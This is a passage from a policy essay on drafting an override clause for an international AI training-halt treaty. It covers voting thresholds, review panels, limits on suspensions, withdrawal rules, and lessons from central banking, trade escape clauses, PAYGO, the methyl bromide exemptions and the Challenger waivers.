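| Public summary on the day of the vote | Outsiders can see who decided and on what ground, and can object | The council may leave out whatever doesn't support its decision |
| Sealed full record | Reviewers can compare the summary with the evidence | The public has to trust the reviewers |
| Delayed release of the full record | Historians, voters and later councils can judge the decision | It comes too late to stop the override, and officials may keep postponing it |

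Publication and review work best together, so the council would publish the summary and give the reviewers the full record on the same day. It could also publish a *cryptographic hash* of the record, a short string of characters calculated from the file. Changing even one word of the record would produce a different string, so officials couldn't secretly improve their reasons after something went wrong.

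Release dates should depend on why the material is secret. Details of an attack could be published 90 days after the owners of the vulnerable software have a fix, and a developer's training methods after two or three years, when they will probably be out of date. Some material, such as instructions for making a biological weapon, should never be published. The reviewers should decide whether to delay release any further, because the council and the developer both have a reason to hide a mistaken override.

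Perez proposes giving supervising authorities and independent evaluators an enforceable right of access to the evidence behind a decision to stop an AI system. Reviewers of an override need the same legal right, or a developer could hand over only favourable test results.

Reasons based on intelligence about other countries are the hardest to review. A government might say that a rival is about to finish a dangerous model but refuse to reveal how it knows, because this would expose an informant. The other members would then have to vote without seeing the evidence. The clause could let that government show the evidence to two reviewers whom it accepts as secure. If it won't show anyone, the council could allow safety testing or defensive work on the halted model but no further training. This would sometimes block a justified override, but otherwise the council would have to accept a claim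 that nobody can check from the government that gains most if the others believe it.

### Choose the reviewer and the effect of a rejection

The Gulf exemption shows why the clause should name the reviewer precisely. Several groups of opponents sued in district courts, but the government argued that only appeals courts could hear such cases. On 23 November 2026, a judge agreed with the government and dismissed one of the lawsuits. *Judge Dismisses Gulf Wildlife Exemption Suit, Citing Appeals-Court Jurisdiction* (2026) reports that it was the third such dismissal that month, and that related cases continue in an appeals court. Almost eight months after the exemption, the opponents still had no ruling on whether it was legal.

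The exemption itself had removed another check. In June, a judge dismissed a challenge to the scientific opinion because the exemption had made the dispute moot (Farah, 2026, *Court dismisses lawsuit over Gulf oil and gas analysis*).

Judges can review national security claims if the law lets them, and they can require support for those claims without rejecting them every time. Law360's *Feds' Wind Farm National Security Claim Faces Skepticism* reports that the Trump administration cited national security to halt construction of offshore wind farms, and that some judges suggested it wasn't doing so in good faith. But Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD* reports that a divided appeals court accepted the Pentagon's security grounds for excluding Anthropic's models from its supply chain.

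National courts would be poor reviewers for an AI treaty because the developer's home court could disagree with courts in other countries. A panel of technical and legal members drawn from the pool of reviewers would be faster. Any four council members should be able to bring a complaint, which is close to the German requirement of a quarter. People outside the council could send the panel evidence but not force a review, because otherwise rival developers might challenge every override.

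A panel is most useful when governments vote in blocs. In the earlier example, ten of a hundred requests are warranted and an override needs ten votes. Suppose the panel rejects 60% of the unwarranted overrides that pass and 10% of the warranted ones. It then stops about two unwarranted overrides if governments vote independently, and about nineteen if they vote in three blocs. In both cases it also stops about one warranted override. These figures assume that the reviewers don't belong to the same blocs, which is another reason to choose them by lot.

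The clause also has to specify what happens to the override if the panel rejects the reasons. The panel could leave the override in force while the council writes better reasons, much as a federal court in Louisiana sent the scientific opinion on Gulf drilling back for revision without cancelling it. This suits a hospital that depends on a halted model, provided that the council has only a week or so to respond.

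Rejecting the reasons after a training run has resumed may achieve nothing. The German court refused in November 2022 to block the €60 billion transfer while it considered the case, and its judgment came about 21 months after the law was signed. The court could still cancel permission to borrow money that the government hadn't spent, but nobody could take back what a developer had learned from a finished run. Training should therefore resume only after the panel approves the reasons. The panel should have ten days to decide, and the run should stay stopped if the panel misses that deadline. The developer could use its chips for other permitted work in the meantime.

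Developers will complain that this gives the panel a second veto. To keep it from becoming one, the panel could follow the German court and ask only whether the council's judgment is plausible, while checking the facts for itself. If the council says that a second test contradicted the first, the panel should read both results. If the council concludes that a hospital's need outweighs a small risk, the panel should reject that conclusion only if no reasonable council could have reached it. A missing date or signature should lead to a correction and never to a rejection.

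### What a signature does to the person who signs

Every member who votes, including those who vote to keep the halt, should sign a statement of reasons. Signing makes members easier to blame, but it also gives them something to show an inquiry. In the Zurich experiment, people judged the same decision more harshly when it turned out badly, and a council member whose override fails should expect the same. The member's best defence is probably a dated record of the test results at the time.

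This protection affects how members vote. The official described earlier, who cares only about blame, overrides a halt when the probability of real danger is below 1%. If a good written record halves the blame for a failed override, that threshold rises to 2%.

This is an improvement for the moderate danger in that example, where an override is worthwhile below 10%, because the official was too cautious and is now slightly less so. But for the extreme danger, where an override is worthwhile only below 0.1%, an official who already accepted ten times that risk will now accept twenty times.

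Published reasons can make officials more reckless about catastrophes, because a well-written file protects them whether or not the decision was right. Where a trigger indicates a possible catastrophe, the clause should require members to state how likely they think the danger is and how much harm the halt is doing. The panel should judge those estimates for itself, not just check that they are plausible. A member who writes that the risk is "below 0.1%" will need far better evidence than one who writes that it is "acceptable".

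## Keep the override rare without driving members out

A two-thirds vote, a cap on computation and a panel of reviewers all add to the burden on a government that wants an override. If the burden is too light, the council will routinely set halts aside, but if it is too heavy, a government with a halted developer may leave the agreement or ignore it. A model of central banks and one of trade agreements help in judging how heavy the burden should be, though neither fits an AI halt closely.

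### A central bank that gives way just enough

Governments are tempted to stimulate the economy before elections. If firms and workers expect this, they raise prices and wages in advance, and the country gets inflation without the extra jobs. A government can avoid the problem by handing the decision to a central banker who dislikes inflation more than it does, but that banker may do too little in a severe recession. In 1992 the political economist Susanne Lohmann proposed a compromise, in which the government keeps the power to overrule the banker but pays a fixed cost for using it. Her model has five steps:

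1. The government appoints the banker and sets the cost of overruling them.
2. Firms and workers fix wages and prices according to the inflation they expect.
3. Something unexpected happens to the economy.
4. The banker sees it and chooses a policy.
5. The government either accepts the policy, or pays the cost and chooses its own.

Suppose the government's loss is the square of the gap, in percentage points, between the inflation it wants and the inflation it gets, and that overruling the banker brings a loss of 9. The government will then tolerate a gap of up to three points, because 3² = 9. In an ordinary year it wants 4% and the banker wants 2%, so its loss is only 4 and the banker can set 2% without being overruled. In a deep recession the government wants 8% and the banker wants 3%. That gap would mean a loss of 25, so the government would overrule. The banker anticipates this and sets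 inflation at 5%, which narrows the gap to three points and leaves the government with no reason to overrule.

In the model, the government never uses its power, yet it gets much of what it wants when it needs it most. Lohmann (2003), in *Why Do Institutions Matter?*, writes that the bank caves in "not all the time, and not all the way, but some". She adds that this requires a person rather than a rule to be in charge of policy.

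An AI trigger leaves no room for this kind of compromise. The model either solves the tenth hacking task or it doesn't, so a council that wants flexibility will have to vote for overrides. The testers could compromise, but that would be worse. If they expect the council to overrule them, they might mark a doubtful tenth success as a failure. The run would then continue without a vote, and the override rate would stay at zero.

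The model also assumes that overruling carries a penalty but doesn't explain why. In later work, Lohmann attributes the penalty to an audience that can punish the government. Voters can punish severely, but they notice only simple events, such as the dismissal of a central banker. Specialists can tell a justified exception from an unjustified one but have less power to punish. Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, regularly missed its own money supply targets but kept its reputation because it explained each miss to a small group of experts who understood the reasons.

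International bodies often lack both audiences. Lohmann suggests this is one reason the International Monetary Fund has a poor record of getting borrowers to keep their promises, since few people have the information, the power and the motive to punish a failure. An AI council would probably have the same difficulty with training halts, because few voters would hear about them. Drafters therefore can't rely on public anger to deter overrides and have to write a deterrent into the clause.

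### Trade agreements with a costly way out

*The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (Rosendorff and Milner, 2001) studies a similar problem between governments. Most trade agreements have an *escape clause*, which lets a country temporarily raise barriers against imports without breaking the agreement. In the paper's model, two countries have agreed to keep barriers low, but pressure from domestic firms to raise them changes unpredictably from one period to the next. Each government can keep its promise, use the escape clause for one period and accept a penalty, or cheat, which ends cooperation for good.

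Let B be what a government would gain from raising barriers in this period, k the penalty for using the escape clause, and K the highest penalty the government would accept to save the agreement. If k is below K, the government escapes and accepts the penalty when B exceeds k, and otherwise keeps its promise. The agreement survives either way. If k is above K, a big enough shock makes the government cheat, and sooner or later such a shock arrives. If k is very low, governments escape so often that the agreement hardly lowers barriers.

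A government that openly pays the penalty also shows the other country that it intends to return to the rules, so the other country has no need to retaliate. The international body only has to confirm that the government paid.

Trade records fit the prediction that governments use an exception more often when they give up less to use it. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the main postwar trade treaty, a government that used the escape clause had to compensate the exporting countries or accept retaliation. Governments used the clause 150 times between 1950 and 1994. They used antidumping duties, which target imports sold at unfairly low prices and required no compensation, more than two thousand times from 1970 onwards. Some governments also pressed exporters into "voluntary" limits on their sales.

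This is better evidence that governments choose the route with the lowest penalty than that a high penalty for using an escape clause makes agreements last. The high penalty kept the official exception rare, but governments protected their industries by other means. Negotiators eventually banned the voluntary limits and made the official exception easier to use by barring retaliation during its first three years.

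An AI council would also have easy ways around a halt, such as correcting a test result or raising the trigger for everyone. If one of these takes less effort than an override, making overrides harder will only lead more governments to use it.

Several assumptions in the trade model also fail for AI halts. An escape from a trade deal does limited damage and then ends, whereas a developer keeps the model it trained during an override. A country can compensate foreign exporters by lowering another barrier, but it can't compensate the victims of a catastrophe. Rosendorff and Milner also assume that the shocks in the two countries are independent. They say relaxing this wouldn't change their main result, but in AI one country's override could be the other's shock. If the council let an American run continue, Chinese developers would have a new reason to demand the same. The trade model also keeps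 the penalty fixed, while in practice each override may lower the penalty for the next.

### What political pressure does to the override rate

The override rate is sensitive to the burden of obtaining an override. Suppose that the government of a halted developer can have the halt set aside if it accepts a total burden of 30, which includes fees, favours to other members and damage to its reputation. Its loss from keeping the halt varies from case to case and is exponentially distributed with a mean of 10, so small losses are common and large ones rare. The chance that the loss exceeds x is e^(−x/10). The government seeks an override only when the loss exceeds 30, which happens in e⁻³, or about 5%, of halts.

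Now suppose the developer threatens to move its jobs abroad, and the government values avoiding this at 20. It will pay for an override whenever its loss plus 20 exceeds 30, so whenever the loss exceeds 10. That happens in e⁻¹, or about 37%, of halts. The council now sets aside about seven times as many halts as it would without the pressure, even though the pressure hasn't made any model safer or any halt more harmful. The case for an override is also weaker on average, because the average loss behind one falls from 40 to 20. Only about one in seven of the overrides granted under pressure would have been worth the price without it.

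Raising the price to 50 brings the override rate under pressure back to 5%. But at that price, a government whose public hospitals depend on a halted model, and which has no powerful developer behind it, would get an override in only 0.7% of cases. It would be fairer to make overrides harder to get where a company stands to profit, for instance by requiring extra votes for commercial training runs.

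The table adds the option of leaving, at an assumed cost to the government of 60. If the override costs more than 60, a government with a large enough loss leaves instead of using it.

| Price of an override | Halts set aside, no pressure | Halts set aside, pressure worth 20 | Halts that make the government leave, no pressure | Halts that make the government leave, pressure worth 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
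| 10 | 36.8% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 30 | 5.0% | 36.8% | 0% | 0% |
| 50 | 0.7% | 5.0% | 0% | 0% |
| 80 | 0% | 0% | 0.2% | 1.8% |

The bottom row has a perfect override rate, but under pressure there is about an 84% chance that at least one government leaves over a hundred halts. A price of 50 works best against pressure here, but only because the example specifies how much a member loses by leaving. Real drafters would have to guess that loss, so it would be safer to start with a moderate price and a scheduled review than to set the price just below the point at which members leave.

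### How an exception becomes routine

Resistance to overrides tends to fall with use. The first government to ask has to persuade members who have never set a halt aside, while the second can point to the first and ask for the same treatment. Suppose resistance starts at 30 and falls by 3 with each override. Without any lobbying, the council would receive about 60 halts, on average, before granting five overrides. It would grant the next five after only about 13 more halts, and no resistance would remain after the tenth override.

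To slow the spread of overrides, the clause could state that an earlier override is never a ground for a new one. Members would still remember the earlier one, but a government seeking an override would have to justify it with its own test results. A blanket override, like Quebec's use of the notwithstanding clause in every law, would remove the deterrent for everyone at once.

Overrides that end without visible harm also make members less careful. In July 1985, for example, NASA imposed a *launch constraint* on the space shuttle after engineers found that a rubber O-ring had failed to seal a booster rocket joint on an earlier flight. The constraint meant the shuttle shouldn't fly until someone had fixed the problem or formally waived the constraint. The manager of the booster project waived it for six flights in a row, and all six returned safely. On 28 January 1986, O-rings in a different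 joint failed and Challenger broke apart, killing its crew of seven.

The presidential commission that investigated the accident found that when that manager's superiors approved the launch, they didn't know about the constraint or the six waivers. NASA had no system that forced every level of management to consider them. The same person had both imposed the constraint and waived it, so each waiver took almost no effort.

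Six safe flights were also much weaker evidence than they must have seemed. If each flight had a 10% chance of disaster, all six would still succeed 53% of the time. An official who initially thought the risk per flight was equally likely to be 10% or 0.1% should, after six successes, still put the chance of the higher figure at about 35%. An AI council would learn even less from six uneventful overrides, because the outcome of a shuttle flight is known within days, while criminals may take months to find a use for a model.

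The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the *normalisation of deviance*. On her account, the engineers and managers examined the damage after each flight and gradually came to treat it as normal, without knowingly breaking the rules. If she is right, more paperwork for each waiver would have done little, because people were already doing it. A limit on the number of waivers would have helped more. An AI clause could say that after two overrides on the same ground, the council can't grant a third until independent engineers have examined why the trigger keeps going off.

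Developers also adapt to how often the council overrides halts. Suppose a developer can spend $40 million on safeguards that would certainly prevent a halt, or skip them and suffer a halt that costs it $100 million unless the council overrides it. If the council overrides 5% of halts, skipping the safeguards costs $95 million on average, so the developer buys them. Once the override rate passes 60%, skipping them is cheaper.

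Developers who expect relief may also sign up customers and hire staff before the test, which makes each halt more harmful. If this raised the average loss in the earlier calculation from 10 to 15, the share of halts set aside at a price of 30 would rise from 5% to 13.5%, even without lobbying. Halts would in fact do more harm, but partly because of the council's own earlier overrides. When the council estimates the harm from a halt, it should therefore leave out commitments the developer made after learning that its model was approaching the trigger.

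### The budget cuts that Congress always cancels

The US Statutory Pay-As-You-Go Act of 2010 (PAYGO) shows how far this can go. It requires that new laws on taxes and *mandatory spending*, such as benefits that continue without annual approval, taken together, do not add to the deficit. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) records each law's average yearly cost on a five-year and a ten-year scorecard. If, when a session of Congress ends, either scorecard shows a debit for the budget year, the president must order automatic cuts large enough to cancel it. The cuts spare some programmes, including Social Security, and can take no more than 4% from Medicare.

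No president has ever ordered these cuts, although Congress has passed many laws that increased the deficit. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Budgetary Effects Excluded or Eliminated from the Statutory Pay-As-You-Go Scorecards* (2026), about $12.1 trillion in costs were excluded or removed from the five-year scorecard between 2010 and 2025, and $17.1 trillion from the ten-year scorecard.

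Congress did this in two ways. Five laws erased accumulated balances, though one of them, in 2018, erased a net saving. More often, Congress kept costs from being counted. It left some or all of the effects of 82 laws off the scorecards, usually through an exemption in the law itself or an emergency declaration. These exclusions account for about 60% of the total. Someone who counted only the formal cancellations would find five in sixteen years and might conclude that Congress rarely used its power.

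Congress's handling of a March 2021 pandemic relief law shows how a delay turns into a cancellation. The law added an estimated $1.9 trillion to deficits over ten years. The Congressional Research Service's *Statutory PAYGO and Budget Reconciliation Legislation* (2026) explains that in December 2021 Congress moved the 2022 debits to 2023. A year later it moved the debits for 2023 and 2024 to 2025, and in December 2024 it set both scorecards to zero. As with the Medicare postponements, each delay made the eventual cut larger and therefore harder to allow.

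Debits built up on the scorecards again within months, mainly because of the tax and spending law of July 2025. By the end of the year they had reached $529 billion a year on one scorecard and $444 billion on the other, according to the Office of Management and Budget's *2025 Statutory Pay-As-You-Go Act Annual Report* (2026). Congress had already passed a law in November that set both balances to zero. Early in 2026 it passed a large spending law that exempted most of its own effects. The office's *Statutory Estimates of Pay-As-You-Go Legislation* (2026), published in June, lists both scorecards at zero.

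The November 2025 law that cancelled the automatic cuts also ended a government shutdown, so a member who wanted to keep the cuts would have had to vote against reopening the government. One Republican, Thomas Massie, proposed an amendment to remove the cancellation, but it had no vote scheduled, according to the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget's *Congress to Wipe $3.4 Trillion from PAYGO Scorecard*. An AI clause should bar the council from attaching an override to its budget or to any other measure that members need to pass.

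The size of the threatened cuts also made them hard to believe. Congress's budget office estimated that the law would in theory require $415 billion of cuts in one year, more than all the spending it could cut. The committee put the actual cut at about $165 billion, including $45 billion from Medicare. A threat to shut down every model a company runs because one failed a test would also be hard to believe, and members are more likely to let a narrow halt stand.

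The committee, which campaigns for lower deficits, still believes that PAYGO stopped many bills from being considered. That is plausible because a party that wants to avoid a fight over exemptions may find savings first or drop the idea. But the claim is almost impossible to check, since a bill that nobody introduces leaves no record. An AI halt that the council always lifted might likewise persuade some developers to install safeguards early, but nobody should rely on that effect.

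The 2025 law also shows how officials can change a measurement instead of cancelling its consequences. Many of its tax cuts extended earlier ones that were about to expire. The law added $3.4 trillion to deficits over ten years compared with a baseline in which the earlier cuts expired. Congress's estimators found that it saved $366 billion compared with a baseline in which they continued. OMB used the required baseline for the official balances, but said that it preferred a different one and listed the law as saving $1.4 trillion. Under OMB's preferred baseline, neither scorecard would have had a debit, and Congress would have had nothing to cancel.

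A council could do the same by changing what counts as training computation. If it stopped counting the computation that a developer uses to generate training data, a run above the limit could fall below it. The agreement should therefore set both the limit and the method of measurement, and require the same number of votes to change either.

### The pesticide exemptions that shrank

Exceptions don't always grow. Methyl bromide, a gas that farmers used to sterilise soil before planting, damages the ozone layer. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, required developed countries to phase it out by 2005 and developing countries by 2015. A government could ask for a *critical-use exemption* if its growers had no technically and economically feasible alternative and going without the gas would significantly disrupt the market. It also had to show that it was working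 to develop and approve alternatives.

The exemptions were large at first. Members approved about 16,000 tonnes for developed countries in 2005, more than half of it for the United States. They had failed to agree on the requests at their regular meeting in 2003 and needed a special one in March 2004. The phase-out must have looked rather ineffective then. By the early 2020s, however, members were approving only a few dozen tonnes a year.

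The procedure made it hard for an exemption to continue unnoticed. A government had to name the crop, the quantity and the year. A committee of technical experts reviewed the request and often recommended a smaller amount, and all the members decided together. Unless they approved a new request, the allowance for the following year was zero. In practice, each approved quantity also limited the next request, since a government that asked for more had to explain why its growers' needs had increased.

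Falling quantities also weakened political support for exemptions. Once most strawberry growers had switched to alternatives, few had reason to lobby for the next exemption, and those who had paid for the change had reason to oppose it. Under PAYGO, by contrast, each postponement made the next cut larger and gave more people a reason to prevent it.

Another exemption in the same treaty makes the yearly review look important. Governments may use methyl bromide to kill pests in traded goods, such as timber and grain, without yearly approval or a cap. That use has stayed at roughly 10,000 tonnes a year, while the uses for which governments had to justify each tonne have nearly disappeared. The comparison isn't perfect, because trade has grown and some importing countries insist on the gas.

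The treaty also has a small emergency allowance. A government can use up to 20 tonnes at once if it notifies the secretariat, and members review the use afterwards. An AI agreement could similarly let a hospital keep using a halted model for a few days without a vote, up to a fixed amount of computation.

The council could copy the falling methyl bromide quantities for training runs. If it allowed 10²⁶ operations in a first suspension and at most half the previous amount in each later one, the total would stay below 2 × 10²⁶ however often members voted to extend. But a yearly review would be much too slow, and a smaller AI exemption isn't always safer. Half as much methyl bromide does about half the damage, but a little extra training may make a nearly finished model dangerous. Growers also had substitutes that improved every year, while a halted developer may have no safe way to get what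 it wants, in which case the pressure for exceptions would continue.

### When a member leaves instead

Keeping overrides rare does no good if governments leave the agreement as a result. A member that receives an override still has inspectors in its data centres and remains subject to the next trigger. Leaving ends both, and may lead the member's rivals to leave too.

Leaving out a withdrawal clause doesn't stop members from leaving. Finke quotes Article 56 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, under which members generally can't withdraw from a treaty that has no such clause, unless they intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it. But reputation might be the only thing keeping a powerful member in an AI agreement. Finke also considers a stronger arrangement, in which members hold the keys to one another's AI infrastructure and can each stop its use, but doesn't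 assume that it will exist.

Finke proposes a notice period of four months, the same as the fastest construction time for a leading data centre. This would be shorter than about 72% of the notice periods in a sample of 86 international agreements.

An override should take less time than the four months' notice required to withdraw. If a council takes five months to decide, a government in a hurry will give notice of withdrawal instead. A government has much more to lose by leaving when an override takes only two or three weeks. The halt should stay in force throughout the notice period, or a developer could resume training on the day its government gave notice. The notice period only delays a determined member, so the other members should use the time to negotiate.

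Some treaties also require a withdrawing government to give its reasons. Under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, a member must give three months' notice and describe the extraordinary events that have endangered its supreme interests. North Korea gave notice in March 1993 and suspended it one day before it took effect. In January 2003 it announced that it was resuming the withdrawal and needed only one more day of notice. Finke notes that the United Nations doesn't recognise the withdrawal as legitimate, but North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. An AI agreement should state that a government that suspends its notice must restart the full notice period if it later decides to leave.

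An override clause can make one legal excuse for leaving harder to use. Article 62 of the Vienna Convention allows withdrawal after a fundamental change of circumstances, but only if the members didn't foresee it. Finke considers one such change likely: a state outside the agreement gets a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the members have. If the override clause names that situation and provides a procedure for it, a government can hardly claim later that nobody foresaw it.

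It is uncertain how many departures an override would prevent. Rosendorff and Milner point out that arms control treaties often have no escape clause. Some of the treaties they name let members withdraw after giving notice, but none seems to let a member suspend its obligations temporarily. They suggest that leaders face fewer sudden demands from interest groups over missiles than over imports. AI resembles trade in that large companies and their customers would press for relief at short notice, but it resembles arms control in the damage a single exception could do. The trade model is therefore a good guide to how often governments will want an exception, but not to how often they should be granted one.

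An override also helps only a government whose need is temporary. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 because it wanted to build missile defences permanently, so a 90-day suspension would not have helped. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided in 2025 to leave the treaty banning anti-personnel landmines because they feared Russia. Ukraine, which couldn't complete a withdrawal while it was at war, declared that it was suspending the treaty, and other members objected that the treaty doesn't allow this. A suspension procedure might have suited Ukraine, but it's less clear that it would have kept the others, who expected the threat to last for many years.

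### Warning signs to track

A council can watch for routine use of the override before it becomes entrenched, but the override rate alone won't be enough. Few halts may occur in the early years, so one or two overrides will be weak evidence. Suppose members designed the clause so that about 5% of halts would qualify. One override in the first five halts could easily be chance. But at a true rate of 5%, the probability of four or more overrides in the first twenty halts is below 2%, so if the council overrides that many, members should find out what has changed.

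| Sign | What to count | Innocent explanation to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| More overrides | The share of triggered halts that the council sets aside | The trigger goes off too easily |
| Repeated extensions | The share of all suspended days that came from extensions | Safeguards took longer to build than anyone expected |
| Shrinking reasons | Facts specific to the case in each statement, and text copied from earlier ones | The cases really are alike |
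| Easier triggers | Runs that continued only because the council changed a threshold, test or counting method | Better evidence showed that the old trigger was wrong |
| More corrections | Results that testers changed after a developer complained | The test was new and had errors |
| Threats to leave | Withdrawal notices, and runs that continued in defiance of a halt | The government wanted to leave for other reasons |

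Weakened triggers will be the hardest to notice, because runs that would have halted continue without anyone requesting an override. The testers can expose them by continuing to apply the original trigger to every new model after the council has replaced it, and publishing the results. Suppose that 40 runs would have set off the original trigger. The council exempted 10 of them in advance, and another 12 continued because it had raised the threshold. The remaining 18 halted, and the council overrode one of those halts. The official override rate is 1 in 18, or about 6%, but 23 of the 40 runs went ahead, or about 58%.

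Some of those 23 may have been safe, since the original trigger could have been too strict. If so, the council should have to defend the new trigger with evidence about the models it let through. An independent office should count the exemptions, because the members who granted them have little reason to do so.

The council should also read the counts of overrides and threats to leave together. Many overrides and no threats suggest that the override is too easy to obtain. No overrides and two withdrawal notices suggest that it is too hard, and the council should ease the requirements before the notice periods run out. If overrides and threats increase together, changing the requirements probably won't help, because members no longer agree on what the halt is for.

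## Worked example: draft a clause and test it in three cases

The clause below is an illustration for an invented council of fifteen governments with one vote each. None of the treaty drafts or studies discussed so far recommends it. A model again triggers the halt by solving ten of twenty hacking tasks. In earlier versions of this example the halt stopped only training. Here it also stops the developer from running the model, because otherwise the panel in paragraph 2 would have nothing to suspend.

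1. *Halt.* When a model meets the trigger, the developer must stop training and running it until the testers confirm that the required safeguards are in place.
2. *Checking.* A panel of three reviewers may suspend the halt once, for up to 14 days, so that testers can check a suspected measurement error. Nobody may train the model during this time. If all three reviewers find that a correct measurement would not have met the trigger, they publish their findings and the halt ends.
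3. *First suspension.* With ten votes, the council may suspend the halt for up to 60 days, for activities that it names. It must first publish the test result, its ground for the suspension, the reason no safer option would do, and each member's vote.
4. *Extension.* With twelve votes, the council may extend the suspension once, by up to 60 days, on the same ground and with new findings.
5. *Limits.* All suspensions for a model and its successors may total no more than 120 days in any two years. Further training in that time may use no more than 10²⁶ operations.
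6. *Default.* If no vote succeeds, the halt stays in force or returns.

### What each number is for

Three reviewers can start work the next day, which fifteen governments probably can't do. All three have to agree before the halt ends because one of them may be careless or under pressure. If each had a 10% chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous model, and they decided independently, a majority vote would clear it 2.8% of the time and a unanimous vote 0.1%. But requiring unanimity also makes it harder to end a halt that was triggered in error. If each reviewer recognises a real error 90% of the time, all three will do so only 73% of the time, and in the other 27% of cases the developer will have to ask the council.

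The 14 days should be enough for testers to repair a few tasks and run them again. The WTO's *Agreement on Safeguards* allows much longer. A government can restrict imports for up to 200 days if it makes a preliminary finding that they are seriously harming an industry and waiting would cause damage that is difficult to repair. These restrictions should take the form of tariffs, which the government refunds if a full investigation doesn't confirm the harm. An AI council can't undo training, so the panel may not permit any.

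The panel will be the easiest way to restart a run, so every halted developer will claim the test was wrong. Allowing only one check prevents repeated claims but not the first.

Lifting a halt requires votes from ten of the council's fifteen members, however many attend, so a bare majority cannot do it. Without such a rule, a small share of members can decide. Israel's parliament, the Knesset, extended the country's state of emergency by a year with 29 votes to seven while 82 of its 120 members were absent, according to JNS's *Israel’s state of emergency extended by a year*. On a fifteen-member council, the same share of members voting in favor would be fewer than four.

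Requiring published findings guards against overrides that nobody can explain, but urgent cases may not be able to wait for them. Suppose criminals shut down several hospitals on a Saturday, and the halted model is the best tool for finding out how they got in. Even if the council wrote its findings in two days, the hospitals would wait until Monday. The clause should therefore list emergency uses that may start at once, with findings due within 72 hours. Training is less urgent and can wait until the findings are published.

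Sixty days gives a hospital time to repair its systems or move to another model. That is far too long for training, so the clause also limits further training to 10²⁶ operations.

Requiring twelve votes for an extension helps prevent a suspension from continuing out of habit. South Africa's *Constitution* also requires more votes for later extensions. A state of emergency there lasts at most 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it, by up to three months at a time and only after a public debate. The first extension needs a majority of all members, and later ones need 60%. The total length of an emergency is not limited, so a government with 60% of the seats could keep extending one unless a court stopped it. On a council of fifteen, 60% would be nine votes, so the illustrative clause is much stricter.

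It may be too strict, because an emergency can still be real after 60 days. A hospital could need the model more in the third month than in the first, and four governments could refuse for reasons unrelated to AI.

The 120-day limit is for cases in which even the higher vote fails to stop renewals. After the 2015 terrorist attacks, France declared a 12-day state of emergency and then renewed it until 2017, according to an article from Temple University. The WTO agreement limits restrictions on a product to eight years, or ten for developing countries, including any provisional period. A government must then generally wait as long as the restrictions lasted, and at least two years, before restricting the same product again. The illustrative clause counts the panel's days too, so a developer that has used all 14 can get an extension of only 46 days.

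A hard 120-day limit may push a state to leave the agreement, because on day 121 a government with a genuine need has no lawful way to meet it. Finke proposes four months' notice for withdrawal, or about 120 days, so a government could also give notice on the day its suspension began, and its developer could keep running the model until the country was out of the agreement. To prevent this, a notice of withdrawal should end any suspension immediately.

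*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, would make leaving much harder. A departing state must give twelve months' notice and, during that time, hand over its large clusters of AI chips or make them permanently unusable. Few governments would leave on those terms over one halted run, but some might refuse to join because of them.

If the halt resumes by default when a suspension ends, deadlock can't keep a model running, but a hospital could lose access because two delegates missed the vote. The council should vote on an extension at least a week before then, so there is time to try again.

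### Case one: a faulty test

On day 0, a model solves its tenth task and the developer stops work on the model. The next day, the developer reports that the model solved three of the ten tasks by finding a password the task designers had left in a setup file, not by breaking in.

The council's staff draw three reviewers by lot on day 2. On day 3 the reviewers publish the claim and suspend the halt, so the testers can run the model but the developer can't train it.

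The testers should repeat all twenty tasks, not just the three in dispute. If they recheck only the successes, a correction can only lower the score, and developers will have an incentive to request one. Suppose that without the password the model fails two of the three disputed tasks but solves another task that it had failed earlier because a server crashed. Its corrected score is nine.

On day 11 all three reviewers agree that the model didn't meet the trigger and publish both sets of results. Training resumes on day 12. A score of nine is uncomfortably close to ten, but the members agreed on ten as the trigger, and the testers will examine the model again at the end of the month.

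If the model had solved all three disputed tasks without the password, the halt would have resumed on day 11. The developer couldn't have asked for another check and would have needed ten votes. It would also have needed ten votes if the tasks had worked properly but involved only obsolete servers, because that objection is about what the test measures, and three reviewers shouldn't decide that on behalf of fifteen governments.

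No government votes in this case, so if the model later does serious damage, ministers will blame the reviewers. In the Zurich experiment, people mostly punished whoever made the final choice, and here three technical experts make it, with no press office to defend them. Some reviewers will protect themselves by refusing to clear any model with a score near the trigger. The council would then receive override requests for needless halts, and its override rate would make it look laxer than it is.

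### Case two: a non-member nearing the same capability

Finke wouldn't recommend a withdrawal clause if no state outside the agreement had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI. A suspension that deals with the risk of an outside state doing so would therefore weaken the argument for a withdrawal clause.

Suppose a sound test has halted a model, and the developer's government then learns that a non-member is catching up.

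| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The model meets the trigger and the developer stops |
| 4 | Its government tells the council that a non-member may have a similar model in five months. It asks to let the developer continue training, and to let security teams use the halted model to find flaws in power grids and hospitals |
| 8 | Two reviewers whom the government trusts with the evidence report that three to nine months is more realistic |
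| 10 | Eleven members vote for the defensive work and seven for the training. The council publishes its findings, without the names of any informants |
| 11 | The security teams start work, and the developer's training stays halted |
| 64 | Twelve members vote for a 60-day extension, after reading a list of the flaws that the teams have repaired |
| 131 | The suspension reaches 120 days and the halt returns |

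The council has a good reason to wait before allowing training. If the rival needs five months, a 60-day halt uses up 40% of the developer's lead, and the council can review the evidence again afterwards. If the rival needs only three months, the same halt uses up two thirds of the lead, so waiting is riskier. Finke takes American models to be about seven months ahead of Chinese ones and assumes that both countries are members. A non-member would probably be further behind.

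The members could also try to slow the rival down. The MIRI Technical Governance Team argues that an agreement can work without every country, because a coalition that controls advanced chips, chip factories and cloud access can deter and detect development elsewhere. In this case the members have detected the project but haven't deterred it, since the non-member already has its chips. But it will need spare parts and more chips, so before the council allows any training, it should have to explain why cutting off those supplies wouldn't be enough. If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies proposes a draft treaty that would allow sabotage or military action against a dangerous project as a last resort, which is a far bigger step than letting security teams borrow a halted model.

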